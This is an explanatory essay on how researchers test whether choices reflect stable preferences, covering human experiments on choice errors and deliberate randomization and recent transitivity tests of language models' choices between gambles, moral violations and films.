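Philosophers have a test that separates indifference from the lack of any settled preference. Suppose someone can't choose between $3,000 and a car. If they are indifferent, adding $100 to the cash should make them choose it, because $3,100 is better than $3,000 and they value $3,000 exactly as much as the car. If they still can't choose, although they clearly prefer $3,100 to $3,000, their preferences are *incomplete*, meaning that they neither prefer one option nor value the two equally.

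This is the *small-improvement argument*. *Hard cases of comparison* lists Ronald de Sousa (1974), Joseph Raz (1986) and Ruth Chang (2002) as sources for it. The argument assumes that anything better than one of two equally good options is also better than the other. *Small amendment arguments* identifies the rationality conditions the argument needs, and argues that rational choice can still be possible with incomplete preferences. Nicolas Espinoza objected in 2008 that it may be indeterminate which option is better, though others dispute this.

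The money and car example from Mazeika and colleagues seems to be the closest anyone has come to running this test on a model. But its steps of $2,000 and $7,000 are too large, because a big enough improvement should settle the choice for almost anyone, including someone with incomplete preferences.

When the improvement is smaller, an order pull can hide its effect. Suppose a model is indifferent, the pull toward "A" is 2 in log-odds, and the extra $100 adds 0.2 to the gap. The model will still usually pick "A" in both orders, so the money seems to make no difference. The probability of choosing the improved option, averaged over both orders, rises only from 50% to 52.1%. A researcher would need nearly 500 runs in each order for that rise to be twice its standard error. Reading the log-odds from an open model avoids this problem.

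Comparing the original with a single small improvement can't show whether a model is indifferent or has no settled preference. A model may pick $3,100 over $3,000 almost every time because it is more money, while the extra $100 barely changes how it compares money with a car. That can happen even if its preferences are complete. A better design would raise the amount in many small steps and, at each one, estimate the log-odds of choosing the money over the car with the effect of option order removed. If the model is indifferent at one amount, the log-odds should cross zero there and keep rising. If it has no settled preference, they should stay near zero over a range of amounts, even though the model reliably prefers more money to less. A very shallow rise would be hard to distinguish from a flat stretch, so the experiment could only limit how strong any preference in that range might be.

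Buchanan and Foster ran a similar test of whether preferences change smoothly. They changed one portfolio in steps from worse than a reference portfolio to better, and the corrected log-odds took values on both sides of zero for all 12 models. Their measure only requires values on both sides, so a model whose log-odds stayed flat over many of the middle steps would also have passed.

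## What do studies of people call error?

People also change their answers when researchers ask them the same question twice. In studies of human choice, *error* means a response that doesn't match the preference the person holds at that moment, for example because they misread a gamble or press the wrong key. Researchers observe only how often people switch answers, so they need a theory of why people switch before they can estimate an error rate.

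### How often people switch

Camerer (1989), in *An Experimental Test of Several Generalized Utility Theories*, gave MBA students at the Wharton business school 13 choices between gambles, including one repeat. One choice in the study was between $5 for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of $5, a 10% chance of $10 and a 10% chance of nothing. On the repeat, 31.6% of 348 students changed their answer. If they had tossed a coin each time, about 50% would have changed. Students who played a gamble for money switched about as often as those who didn't. Camerer also cites a rate of 26.5% from a 1987 paper by the economists Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden.

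These rates are high partly because the choices were close. In the pairs with small stakes, both gambles had the same average payout, so many students probably had only a weak preference. They also had no way to say they were indifferent. Camerer therefore attributes the switches to a mixture of mistakes and arbitrary choices between gambles that a student valued equally. Only the mistakes are errors in the sense defined above.

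Students switched more often when more questions came between the two presentations. The paper gives the rate for immediate repeats, and the rates in the other two rows can be calculated from its totals.

| Other pairs in between | Students | Changed their answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 13% |
| One to three | 82 | 28% |
| Four or more | 236 | 35% |

Camerer suggests that memory plays a part. A student who sees the same pair twice in a row can remember the first answer and repeat it, so the lowest rate may understate how noisy the choices were. Students may also have changed how they thought about gambles as they went along. The rate for immediate repeats is also uncertain because it comes from only four switches.

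### How researchers construct a repeat

People remember earlier questions, so researchers try to disguise a repeated question, and doing so changes more than running a prompt again would.

Camerer randomised the order of the pairs and the side of the page each gamble appeared on. Hey and Orme (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, asked the same 100 questions on two occasions. Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*, reversed the positions of the options and changed the prizes, so their second question was similar to the first but not identical. They mixed both questions into rounds of 131 to 164 choices.

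People in these experiments may switch their choice because of a slip, but also because of the position of the options, the questions in between, tiredness, learning or a change of mood. A human reversal rate can therefore include effects that researchers would count as prompt variation in a language model. Camerer checked the effect of position and found that students switched about as often whether or not the gambles had changed sides. The gap between the two presentations mattered more.

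### Slips, noisy values and changing preferences

Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between $40 for certain and an even chance of $100 or nothing, and takes the cash 70% of the time. If the answers are independent, two of them will differ 42% of the time. At least three accounts can explain why the answers vary.

On the *slip* account, the person prefers the cash but picks the gamble by mistake with a fixed probability, here 30%. David Harless and Colin Camerer used this account in 1994, with the same error probability for every person and question. Braga's *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?* describes a suggestion by Graham Loomes and colleagues that slips happen when attention lapses and the person picks at random. Half of those random picks would be right, so an error rate of 30% would require lapses on 60% of choices, which seems too many for someone taking the task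 seriously.

Hey and Orme add noise to the comparison of values instead, much like the Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to language models' choices. The person picks option X over option Y when the true difference in value, $V$, plus a random number from a bell curve centred on zero is positive. Close choices therefore vary most:

| $V$, in standard deviations of the noise | Chance of choosing X | Chance that two answers disagree |
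|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 43% |
| 1 | 84% | 27% |
| 2 | 98% | 4% |

The person who takes the cash 70% of the time would have a difference of about 0.52. This utility-noise account still treats the other 30% of choices as errors, but it predicts fewer errors when one option is much better.

In a *random preference model*, which Loomes and Sugden proposed in 1995, the same person makes no errors. They have a collection of complete rankings, draw one at random for each choice, and follow it. The cash ranks above the gamble in 70% of the draws, perhaps because the person usually feels cautious but sometimes feels adventurous. The same reversal rate of 42% can therefore imply an error rate of 30% or zero, depending on the model.

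Comparing different questions helps distinguish the accounts. A single slip rate can't explain why people switch often on some questions and almost never on others, and Harless and Camerer's own analysis rejected it. Ballinger and Wilcox (1997), in *Decisions, Error and Heterogeneity*, tested six restrictions on choice errors. Two held up, but none of the restrictions on how people differ from one another did. An average error rate may therefore describe few of the people it was calculated from.

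The utility-noise account is hard to reconcile with people's consistency when one option is obviously better by a small amount. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) asked 80 students to choose between a guaranteed 98 tokens and a guaranteed 103 tokens, with 20 tokens worth a dollar. They asked three times, with other questions in between, and no student's answer varied. Yet 39% of the same students varied their answers when choosing between two lotteries whose average payouts differed by 7.25 tokens. If noise depended only on the difference in value, some students' answers should have varied in the choice between 98 and 103 tokens too.

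A random preference model explains this easily, since every sensible ranking puts more money above less. But it doesn't allow for mistakes on such questions, and people do make a few. *Why Is Choice Stochastic?* (Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 4 of 103 participants gave inconsistent answers to the 98-or-103 question. Braga concludes from earlier comparisons that combined models work best. In one of those comparisons, a random preference model with a small fixed chance of a mistake fitted the data better than a utility noise model with the same addition.

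### The true-and-error model

The *true-and-error model* uses the timing of people's answers to separate errors from changes of preference. Researchers divide an experiment into blocks and ask each question twice in every block. They assume that a person's true preference stays fixed within a block but may change between blocks, and that each answer has an independent chance of being an error.

Let S be a safe option and R a risky one. If $p$ is the probability that the person truly prefers S in a given block, and $e$ is the error rate, which must be below one half, then the two answers in a block have these probabilities:

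$$P(SS) = p(1-e)^2 + (1-p)e^2$$

$$P(RR) = (1-p)(1-e)^2 + pe^2$$

$$P(\text{disagree}) = 2e(1-e)$$

Someone who prefers S answers S twice by making no error, and someone who prefers R answers S twice by making two. The answers disagree only when exactly one of them is an error. This is equally likely whichever option the person prefers, so $p$ doesn't appear in the last formula. If $d$ is the rate of disagreement within blocks, the error rate is

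$$e = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2d}}{2}$$

A disagreement rate of 18% therefore implies an error rate of 10%.

Once researchers know the error rate, they can look for changes of preference between blocks. If the true preference changes from one block to another with probability $c$, an answer from the first and an answer from the second will disagree with probability

$$2e(1-e) + c\,[1-4e(1-e)]$$

With an error rate of 10%, the rate of disagreement between blocks is $0.18 + 0.64c$, where $c$ is the share of comparisons in which the preference changed. If answers disagree 18% of the time within blocks and 34% of the time between them, the preference changed in a quarter of the comparisons.

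Two people can choose the safe option equally often and still give very different pairs of answers. Suppose one tosses a coin for every choice, while the other prefers the safe option in half of the blocks and the risky one in the rest, with a 10% error rate.

| Person | Safe twice | One of each | Risky twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Changes preference between blocks | 41% | 18% | 41% |

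Birnbaum and Bahra applied the model to pairs in which one gamble was objectively better. In one pair, gamble G paid $96 with a probability of 90%, $14 with 5% and $12 with 5%. Gamble F paid $96 with 85%, $90 with 5% and $12 with 10%. G *dominates* F, meaning that G is at least as likely as F to pay any given amount or more, and is more likely to for some amounts. Many people prefer F anyway, perhaps because it lists two large prizes. Cumulative prospect theory, a leading theory of risky choice, implies that people choose a dominated gamble only by mistake, so the researchers wanted to know whether these choices were errors.

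They illustrate the calculation with invented participants who each complete 20 blocks. Jane picks the dominated gamble in 33% of her choices, and her two answers disagree in nine blocks, which implies an error rate of 34%. At that rate, she should pick the dominated gamble both times in about 2.3 blocks even if she never prefers it. She does so in two, so errors can explain all of her dominated choices. Joe picks the dominated gamble in 30% of his choices, but his two answers disagree in only four blocks, which implies an error rate of about 11%. At that rate, errors should lead him to pick it both times in about 0.3 blocks, but he does so in four. Under the model, Joe truly preferred the dominated gamble in about a quarter of the blocks.

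The real participants were 102 students who attended two sessions a week apart. The median student chose the dominated gamble 69% of the time. The model's median estimates were a 17% error rate and an 88% probability that a student truly preferred the dominated gamble in a given block. It estimated that 39 students preferred that gamble in every block. An economist might call choices of the dominated gamble mistakes, but the students made them too consistently for most to be errors in the model's sense.

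The model assumes that the two questions in a block are equivalent, which isn't always true when researchers disguise a repeat. It fitted 7 of the 102 students poorly. In 21 blocks, one of them chose the dominated gamble 20 times on one version of the question and three times on the other. This student was evidently responding to a difference between the versions. A milder difference of this kind would be harder to notice, and the model would count it as error.

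A change of preference within a block also counts as error. Suppose someone slips on 5% of answers and has a 10% chance of changing their preference between the two questions in a block. The two answers would disagree 17.6% of the time, and the model would estimate an error rate of nearly 10%, about twice the true rate. Birnbaum and Bahra acknowledge that people may revise their preferences from one question to the next.

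### Are repeated choices independent?

When Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober tested in 2011 whether people's preferences form consistent rankings, they instead used a random preference model, in which the person draws a new ranking for every choice. According to Birnbaum's *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (2011), they tried to make repeated choices independent by putting other questions between them and not letting participants look back at earlier answers.

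On this view, a disagreement rate of 18% needn't involve any error. Suppose someone faces the same choice twice and draws a new ranking each time, with a 90% chance that the safe option is on top. Their two answers will differ 18% of the time. Both sides accept that preferences can change, but Regenwetter and colleagues assume a new draw for each choice, while Birnbaum assumes that a preference lasts for a whole block.

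Birnbaum objects that Regenwetter and colleagues analysed only the overall share of choices for each option. That share is 50% for both people in the table above, so it can't distinguish someone who tosses a coin from someone whose preference lasts for a block. The pairs of answers can distinguish them. If choices are independent, the probability of answering S twice in a block is the product of the probabilities of answering S each time, which is 25% here. The person who changes preference between blocks answers S twice in 41% of blocks.

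Birnbaum and Bahra made this comparison for 46 students whose preference between the dominated gamble and the better one appeared to change between blocks. Of these, 34 picked the dominated gamble twice in a block more often than independence predicts, and 12 did so less often. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the way the researchers selected the students favoured this result. The model tends to estimate a changing preference when matching answers are more common than independence predicts.

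Their other test is more convincing. Students chose between a safe and a risky gamble, for example one paying $2, $35 or $40 and one paying $2, $5 or $95, with every prize equally likely. They also chose between the same gambles with the shared $2 prize replaced by $98. Many took the safe gamble in the first case and the risky one in the second. Birnbaum and Bahra counted how often a student gave this combination twice in one block. In all seven versions of the test, more students exceeded the rate independence predicts than fell short of it, and the difference was significant in six.

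Among students who completed at least ten blocks, the average share of dominated choices also fell, from 69% in the first two blocks to 60% in the ninth and tenth. This is further evidence against the assumption in Regenwetter and colleagues' analysis that choice probabilities stay constant throughout the study, at least for long experiments.

But evidence that preferences persist doesn't show that the remaining variation is error. If a person always prefers S and has an error rate of 10%, the true-and-error model also predicts independent choices. Their repeated answers to that question would look exactly like those of someone who draws a ranking favouring S 90% of the time and never makes an error, so calling the other 10% of choices errors would be an assumption of the model.

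### Switching on purpose

People may also vary their answers deliberately. In Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment, the computer picked one of the main choices at random and paid the participant according to it. A student who answered the same question three times, choosing lottery A twice and lottery B once, would have a two-thirds chance of playing A if the computer picked that question. Under standard expected utility theory, such a mixture is never better than the better of the two lotteries, but some other theories allow people to prefer it. For example, someone who is unsure how much risk to accept might use the mixture to hedge between a lottery that appeals to a cautious person and one that appeals to a bold person.

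Agranov and Ortoleva first asked students ten questions, with the repeats far apart and unannounced. Later they asked seven of the questions three times in a row and told the students about the repetition in advance. They classed four questions as hard because neither lottery was clearly better. In one of these questions, the first lottery paid 38, 38, 38 or 77 tokens and the second paid 16, 16, 94 or 94, depending on the roll of a four-sided die.

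When the repeats were far apart, 90% of students varied their answers on at least one question. When the repeats came in a row, 71% did, almost only on hard questions. These figures are much higher than a reversal rate because each student had several chances to vary. On an average hard question, 46% of students varied when the repeats were far apart and 41% when they came in a row. If three answers to a two-way choice aren't all the same, two of the three pairs disagree. Two answers to a hard question therefore disagreed about 31% of the time when the repeats were far apart and 27% when they came in a row, close to the rates in the older experiments.

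Several results suggest that students varied their answers on purpose. When a hard question was repeated in a row, they took a median of seven seconds over the first answer and two over each of the others, so they probably weren't reconsidering the choice each time. Elsewhere in the experiment, 29% paid a token at least once to let a simulated coin choose between the lotteries. At the end, the researchers asked the students why they had given different answers to the same question in a row. Two coders agreed on how to classify the explanations of 52 students who had done so. Of these, 41 described a deliberate choice, six said they had changed their mind, and one said they were indifferent. Hedging was a common explanation, though people can invent reasons afterwards.

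Deliberate variation isn't error, because the student intends to give both answers. It also doesn't show that the preference changed, since a student can prefer the same mixture of answers throughout. Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that deliberate randomization was the main source of variation in their data. They acknowledge that this conclusion assumes any random component of a student's preferences or judgment stays the same when a question is repeated in a row. If that component changes with every answer, the noise accounts can also explain the switches.

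Alós-Ferrer and colleagues argue that ordinary noise explains the variation when repeats are far apart. They point out that the hard questions were also the ones whose options had similar average payouts. These payouts differed by at most 7.25 tokens on hard questions and by at least 15 on easy ones. The utility-noise account therefore predicts the observed concentration of switches on hard questions.

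To test this, they gave 103 participants 37 pairs of lotteries, including many of intermediate difficulty, and asked about each pair four times. They used 20 other pairs to estimate each participant's attitude to risk, so they could calculate how close in value the lotteries in each pair were for that person without using the repeated answers. Participants were less consistent when the lotteries were closer in value. Overall, participants varied their four answers to the same pair 18.8% of the time.

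The same participants later chose an urn for each pair. Each urn held four balls, and the mix of balls set the chance of playing each lottery at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. In 945 cases participants chose a mixture, but their four earlier answers matched it only 15% of the time. Someone who randomised separately on each choice, using the mixtures that participants chose, would match about 41% of the time, because four random choices often miss the intended proportions. The observed rate is far lower, so the earlier answers don't look like attempts to produce the same mixtures.

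The full results also show that in 61% of the cases where participants chose a mixture, they had earlier given the same answer all four times. In about half of the cases where their answers had varied, they chose an urn that gave them one lottery for certain. They may have changed their minds between the two parts of the experiment, but a stable wish to randomise can't explain most of this behaviour.

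Price also affects how often people choose to randomise. In another experiment, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues offered 221 participants a coin flip as a third option. Participants took it 11.9% of the time when it was free and 4.5% of the time when it cost between 10 and 50 pence, and 165 of them never paid for a flip.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept the repeats in a row as convincing evidence that some people want to randomise when the opportunity is obvious. They add that announcing the repeats may encourage participants to vary their choices, because they may think the experimenter expects it.

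## Do repeated choices look like one ranking plus random errors?

The slip, utility-noise and random preference accounts can all explain why someone takes the cash 70% of the time. They make different predictions when there are three or more options, because each restricts how the choice probabilities for different pairs can relate to one another. Researchers have recently used these predictions to test language models.

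### Three conditions on choice probabilities

Let $P_{AB}$ be the probability of choosing A over B. *Weak stochastic transitivity* requires that $P_{AC}$ be at least 0.5 whenever $P_{AB}$ and $P_{BC}$ are both at least 0.5. If this holds for every three options in a set, the majority choices form a ranking. Otherwise, some of them form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

*Strong stochastic transitivity* is stricter. If $P_{AB}$ and $P_{BC}$ are both at least 0.5, it requires

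$$P_{AC} \ge \max(P_{AB}, P_{BC})$$

If A is better than B and B is better than C, the gap between A and C is at least as large as the gap between A and B or between B and C. If every comparison is equally noisy, the choice between A and C should then be at least as one-sided as the other two choices.

The *triangle inequality* follows from a random preference model, in which each choice comes from a complete ranking drawn at random:

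$$P_{AB} + P_{BC} - 1 \le P_{AC} \le P_{AB} + P_{BC}$$

Suppose a model chooses A over B with probability 0.9, B over C with probability 0.9, and A over C with probability 0.6. The majority choices form the ranking A, B, C, so weak transitivity holds. Strong transitivity fails because 0.6 is less than 0.9. The triangle inequality also fails, so no collection of rankings can produce these probabilities. At most 10% of the rankings could put B above A, and at most 10% could put C above B, so at least 80% would have to put A above C. A single ranking with a fixed error rate of 10% can't produce them either, because it would give 0.9 for all three pairs.

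| $P_{AB}$ | $P_{BC}$ | $P_{AC}$ | Weak | Strong | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The last row shows that majority choices can form a cycle even when no individual ranking contains one. The choices in that row come from drawing the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB equally often. Two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. In *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023) analysed the repeated choices of 26 people and found this pattern in four of them, who violated weak transitivity but fitted a random preference model.

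For a single-token answer, changing the temperature can change whether the triangle inequality holds, but not whether weak or strong transitivity holds. Those two depend only on the order of the probabilities and on which are above 0.5, and temperature changes neither. Doubling the temperature turns 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, which violate the triangle inequality, into 0.75, 0.75 and 0.55, which satisfy it. With greedy decoding every probability is 0 or 1, so all three conditions hold exactly when the choices contain no cycles.

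### Choices between gambles

In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) ran an early test on ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. They took five sets of five gambles from experiments on people. Within each set, the prize falls as the chance of winning rises. One set runs from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. The models chose one gamble from every pair, shown in both orders, with ten random seeds and six ways of expressing the odds and the money in the prompt.

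The researchers calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the answers fit a condition with how well they fit a model without that condition. Only 11 of 600 Bayes factors gave substantial evidence of a violation. Ten were evidence against a mixture of rankings, and one was evidence against weak transitivity. All 11 came from chat or instruct versions, including seven from Llama 3 8B Instruct.

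This is weak evidence that the models had orderly preferences. The researchers combined the two option orders before testing, so a model that always picked the first gamble would appear to choose each gamble 50% of the time in every pair and show no violation. They also had only 20 answers per pair, which is too few to detect small violations.

Their later study, *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2026), found many more failures. It gave the same gambles to 20 open models and read the probabilities of the first token instead of sampling answers. Weak transitivity failed in about 26% of the combinations of model, gamble set and format, and the mixture condition in about 11%.

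Part of the increase probably comes from the method. When a researcher reads the three probabilities directly, values of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.49 count as a violation of weak transitivity, even though twenty sampled answers per pair could not distinguish them from three even splits. A set also fails if any of its ten triples (groups of three gambles) fails. At a temperature of 1, only 330 of the 6,000 triples (5.5%) formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if a coin toss decided each pair.

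In 222 of the 330 cycles, the model chose the larger prize when the odds were close and the better odds when they were far apart. The psychologist Amos Tversky reported this pattern in people in 1969 and explained it as a rule of ignoring small differences in the odds. Random errors would produce cycles in both directions about equally often, so the cycles weren't entirely random. But 54 of the 222 came from one model, Qwen 3 30B, and five of the 20 models had more cycles in the opposite direction.

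Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 2 had little effect on weak transitivity but increased the average number of sets that satisfied the mixture condition from 25.2 to 28.1 out of 30. Song and colleagues attribute this increase to probabilities moving towards 50% rather than to more coherent preferences. Showing 12 of the models their ten most recent choices had a much larger effect, reducing the average number of sets that satisfied weak transitivity from 22.7 to 11.1.

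### What violations of strong transitivity rule out

Aviral Chawla, William Thompson and Jean-Gabriel Young tested strong transitivity in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. Seven open-weight models compared 50 items in each of four tasks. They judged which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which US city had more people, and which isotope had the longer half-life. The car dilemmas came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected people's answers to such questions.

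For every triple, the researchers measured how far $P_{AC}$ fell below the level that strong transitivity requires. Sampling produces some shortfalls by chance, so the researchers compared the average shortfall with the average in simulated data, where each choice probability depended only on the difference between the two items' overall win rates. The observed average exceeded the simulated one by a statistically significant amount for all 28 combinations of model and task, in each of eight conditions that held the prompt and option order fixed. The largest typical excess was 9 percentage points, for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas. Pooling different prompts or option orders therefore can't explain all the violations.

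The researchers conclude that no single ranking with random noise fits these choices. They state that all random utility models with independent, identically distributed noise satisfy strong transitivity, and they include Thurstonian models among them. This is correct if every outcome has the same variance, but Mazeika and colleagues' Thurstonian model gives each outcome its own. Consider three outcomes:

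| Outcome | Mean utility | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0 | 0.1 |
| C | −0.5 | 2 |

The formula gives probabilities of about 1.00 for A over B, 0.60 for B over C and 0.77 for A over C. Strong transitivity would require the probability for A over C to be about 1.00. It is violated even though the mean utilities form a single ranking, because C's utility varies so much that it sometimes exceeds A's or B's. Violations of strong transitivity therefore don't rule out the kind of model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted.

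A test of *moderate stochastic transitivity* would be more informative. This condition requires $P_{AC}$ to be at least as large as the smaller of the other two probabilities, and every Thurstonian model with independent noise satisfies it, whatever the variances. Some choices seem to violate it. GPT-OSS 20B usually chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete. However, this cycle is only one triple, which Chawla and colleagues picked as an illustration.

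The letters that identify the items may also cause violations of strong transitivity, even if the model has one ranking with equal noise. The published procedure draws two random letters for each pair and keeps them for every prompt, order and repeat. If a model favours some letters over others, each pair gets its own bias towards one item, and more repeats won't cancel it. Holding the prompt and the order fixed doesn't remove this bias, but drawing new letters for every run would.

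### Do several rankings fit better?

Chawla and colleagues propose that the models draw on several rankings. They start from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item $i$ a score $\theta_i$ and applies the logistic function $\sigma$ to the difference between two scores. Their mixture has up to five components, each with its own scores. The probability of choosing item $i$ over item $j$ is

$$p_{ij} = \sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\sigma(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})\right]$$

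where $\pi_k$ is the share of choices that follow component $k$, and $\alpha_k$ is the chance that the model tosses a coin instead of using that component's scores.

A mixture has more parameters than a single ranking, so it will fit the same data at least as well. The researchers therefore hid all the answers for a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. The mixture matched or beat a single Bradley–Terry model in most cases. It helped most on half-lives and car dilemmas, and little or not at all on city populations and jokes.

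The effective number of components varied widely. On the car dilemmas, it was 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B, 2.6 for the human data and 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. The DeepSeek figure is close to the limit of five, and in simulations the method was less accurate with five components than with four or fewer.

Extra components don't necessarily represent different values. DeepSeek-R1 14B also needed about three components for city populations, where there is one correct ranking. Two of them, with a combined weight of 41%, placed Denver third among the 50 cities, while the main component placed it 41st. The researchers interpret this as persistent confusion about particular cities.

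Violations of strong transitivity don't necessarily indicate several rankings either. In eight of the 28 combinations, the method found only one component, yet violations exceeded the simulated level. One of these was OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, which had the fifth-largest excess. Something other than a mixture of rankings must explain the violations in these eight cases, perhaps unequal noise or the letters.

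The evidence for separate rankings is also indirect. The researchers fitted the mixture to counts that combined four prompts and both option orders, so some components may partly reflect the prompts. The mixture also uses only the total number of times each item won, which can't show that any particular run followed one component. The true-and-error model, by contrast, uses pairs of answers from the same block. Choice data in general have a related limit. *Nontransitive Preferences and Stochastic Rationalizability* (Fosgerau and Rehbeck, 2023) proves that a large class of nontransitive preferences produces the same choice probabilities as a transitive model in which people may prefer some randomness. Fosgerau and Rehbeck suggest using other evidence, such as decision times, to distinguish the two.

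Even if a mixture fits perfectly, the model's choices may not be rational as a whole. Ok and Tserenjigmid give the example of a politician who is equally likely to speak as a committed republican or a socialist each time they express an opinion. Each set of views may be coherent, but most people wouldn't call the politician rational.

The triangle inequality is a more direct test of the mixture. A single Bradley–Terry model satisfies it for every triple, and so does an even coin toss. Weighted averaging preserves the inequality, so a mixture of any number of Bradley–Terry models satisfies it too. If a language model's true choice probabilities violate the inequality under one prompt, no such mixture can describe them exactly.

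### Moral choices

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, ran this kind of test on five models. The models read two short descriptions of wrongdoing at a time and had to say which was morally worse. Each act violated one of seven moral values. For example, a man who stops his wife from leaving home violates liberty, and a US ambassador who jokes abroad about the stupidity of Americans violates loyalty.

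The descriptions came in six blocks, ordered from most to least severe, and each block had one description for each value. The researchers presented all 21 pairs from each block in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in total. They read the probabilities of the first token with reasoning turned off, so sampling noise did not affect the results.

They tested whether the majority choices in each set formed a ranking, and whether that ranking was *decisive*, meaning that the higher-ranked option in every pair was chosen with a probability of at least 0.9. They also tested whether a mixture of rankings could produce the choice probabilities. With seven options, probabilities can satisfy the triangle inequality even when no mixture of rankings produces them, so they checked directly against all 5,040 possible rankings.

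| Model | Single ranking | Decisive ranking | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All models | 36 of 60 | 8 | 13 |

The first column makes the choices look more disorderly than they were, because a set of seven options contains 35 triples and a single cycle prevents a ranking. In 15 of the 24 sets that failed, the full results list only one cycle. Across all 60 sets, about 2% of the triples formed cycles. If the models had chosen at random, only 0.24% of the sets would have produced a ranking, but 60% did.

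The last column is evidence against mixtures of rankings for these items. In 47 of the 60 sets, no mixture of rankings, including any mixture of Bradley–Terry models, fits the probabilities exactly. But the mixture test is very strict when choices are almost certain. Probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.97 violate the triangle inequality by 0.01, although a model with those probabilities almost always follows one ranking. At least three of the eight decisive sets failed the test. Some other failures may be just as small, but we can't tell how many from a count of passes and failures.

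Probabilities near 0.5 can therefore easily violate weak transitivity while fitting a mixture, and probabilities near 1 can satisfy weak transitivity without fitting a mixture. This helps explain why, in the later gambling study, base models (which have had no training to follow instructions) satisfied weak transitivity less often than instruction-tuned models but satisfied the mixture condition more often.

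Switching the order of the options changed the ranking or the list of cycles in 26 of 30 comparisons, one for each combination of model and block. Some changes were minor, such as two neighbouring values swapping places in GPT-5.2's most severe block. In Grok's most severe block, however, the ranking almost completely reversed. Grok judged the man who confined his wife to be the worst of the seven with one order, and the ambassador's joke to be the worst with the other.

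An option order effect can produce a perfect ranking by itself. Suppose the prompts always list A before B, B before C and A before C. A model that always picks the first option will appear to rank them A, B, C, and reversing the options in every prompt will give C, B, A. This could explain the near-reversal in Grok's answers if the prompts listed the seven values in a fixed sequence like this. One of Grok's two rankings for that block was decisive, so even a decisive ranking may be weak evidence of which situation the model considers worse.

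### Rankings created by averaging

Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets. The averages for every model except Llama 4 formed a single ranking and also fitted a mixture. Gemini's averages fitted a mixture even though none of its separate sets did. All four models ranked physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad.

Averaging can produce a ranking from sets that contain none:

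| | $P_{AB}$ | $P_{BC}$ | $P_{AC}$ | Majority choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | A over B, B over C, C over A |
| Set 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | B over A, C over B, A over C |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.65 | A over B, B over C, A over C |

Both sets violate all three conditions, but their average satisfies them all. Averaging can also break weak transitivity, since two sets that each contain a ranking can average to a cycle. But if every set fits a mixture of rankings, so does the average. Pooling therefore makes the mixture condition easier to satisfy, which is another reason for caution about mixtures fitted to counts from several prompts.

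Wasson and colleagues call the averaged rankings an artefact and report that they match none of the separate sets. That is true of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, but the full results show that GPT-5.2 produced exactly its averaged ranking in the fourth block, in both option orders.

The result also depends on what the researcher averages over. Averaging the two orders of the same pair can cancel a pull towards one position, as in the earlier examples. Averaging the six blocks mixes different questions, because each block describes different acts. A model could reasonably rank whipping a pony as worse than one breach of loyalty but less bad than another, so a change of ranking between blocks isn't necessarily inconsistent. The averaged ranking may also reflect how bad the chosen examples were, since people rated the example of physical harm as worse than the example of disloyalty in every block.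 Averaging the two orders within each block, and then testing the blocks separately, would avoid both the pull towards one position and the mixing of different questions.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies used different items and different standards for a violation, so their main results are hard to compare. But three of the results can be expressed as the share of triples that form a cycle.

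| Study | Items | How the researchers obtained choices | Triples that form a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, 2026 | Gambles | First-token probabilities, averaged over both orders | 5.5% |
| Wasson and colleagues | Moral violations | First-token probabilities, each order separate | About 2% |
| Jee and Shaw | Films | Greedy answers, random order | 3.8–12.7%, depending on the model |

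*Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (Jee and Shaw, 2026) asked eight language models which of two films they preferred, with 200 films and 20,000 comparisons per model. The language models' choices formed fewer cycles than the 16–20% of triples that did so in data simulated from the fitted Bradley–Terry models, so they were more orderly than a single ranking with Bradley–Terry noise would predict. This is probably partly because the study used a temperature of 0, whereas a Bradley–Terry model treats each answer as a random draw. The temperature of 0 also means that the study can't test strong transitivity or the triangle inequality in their full form.

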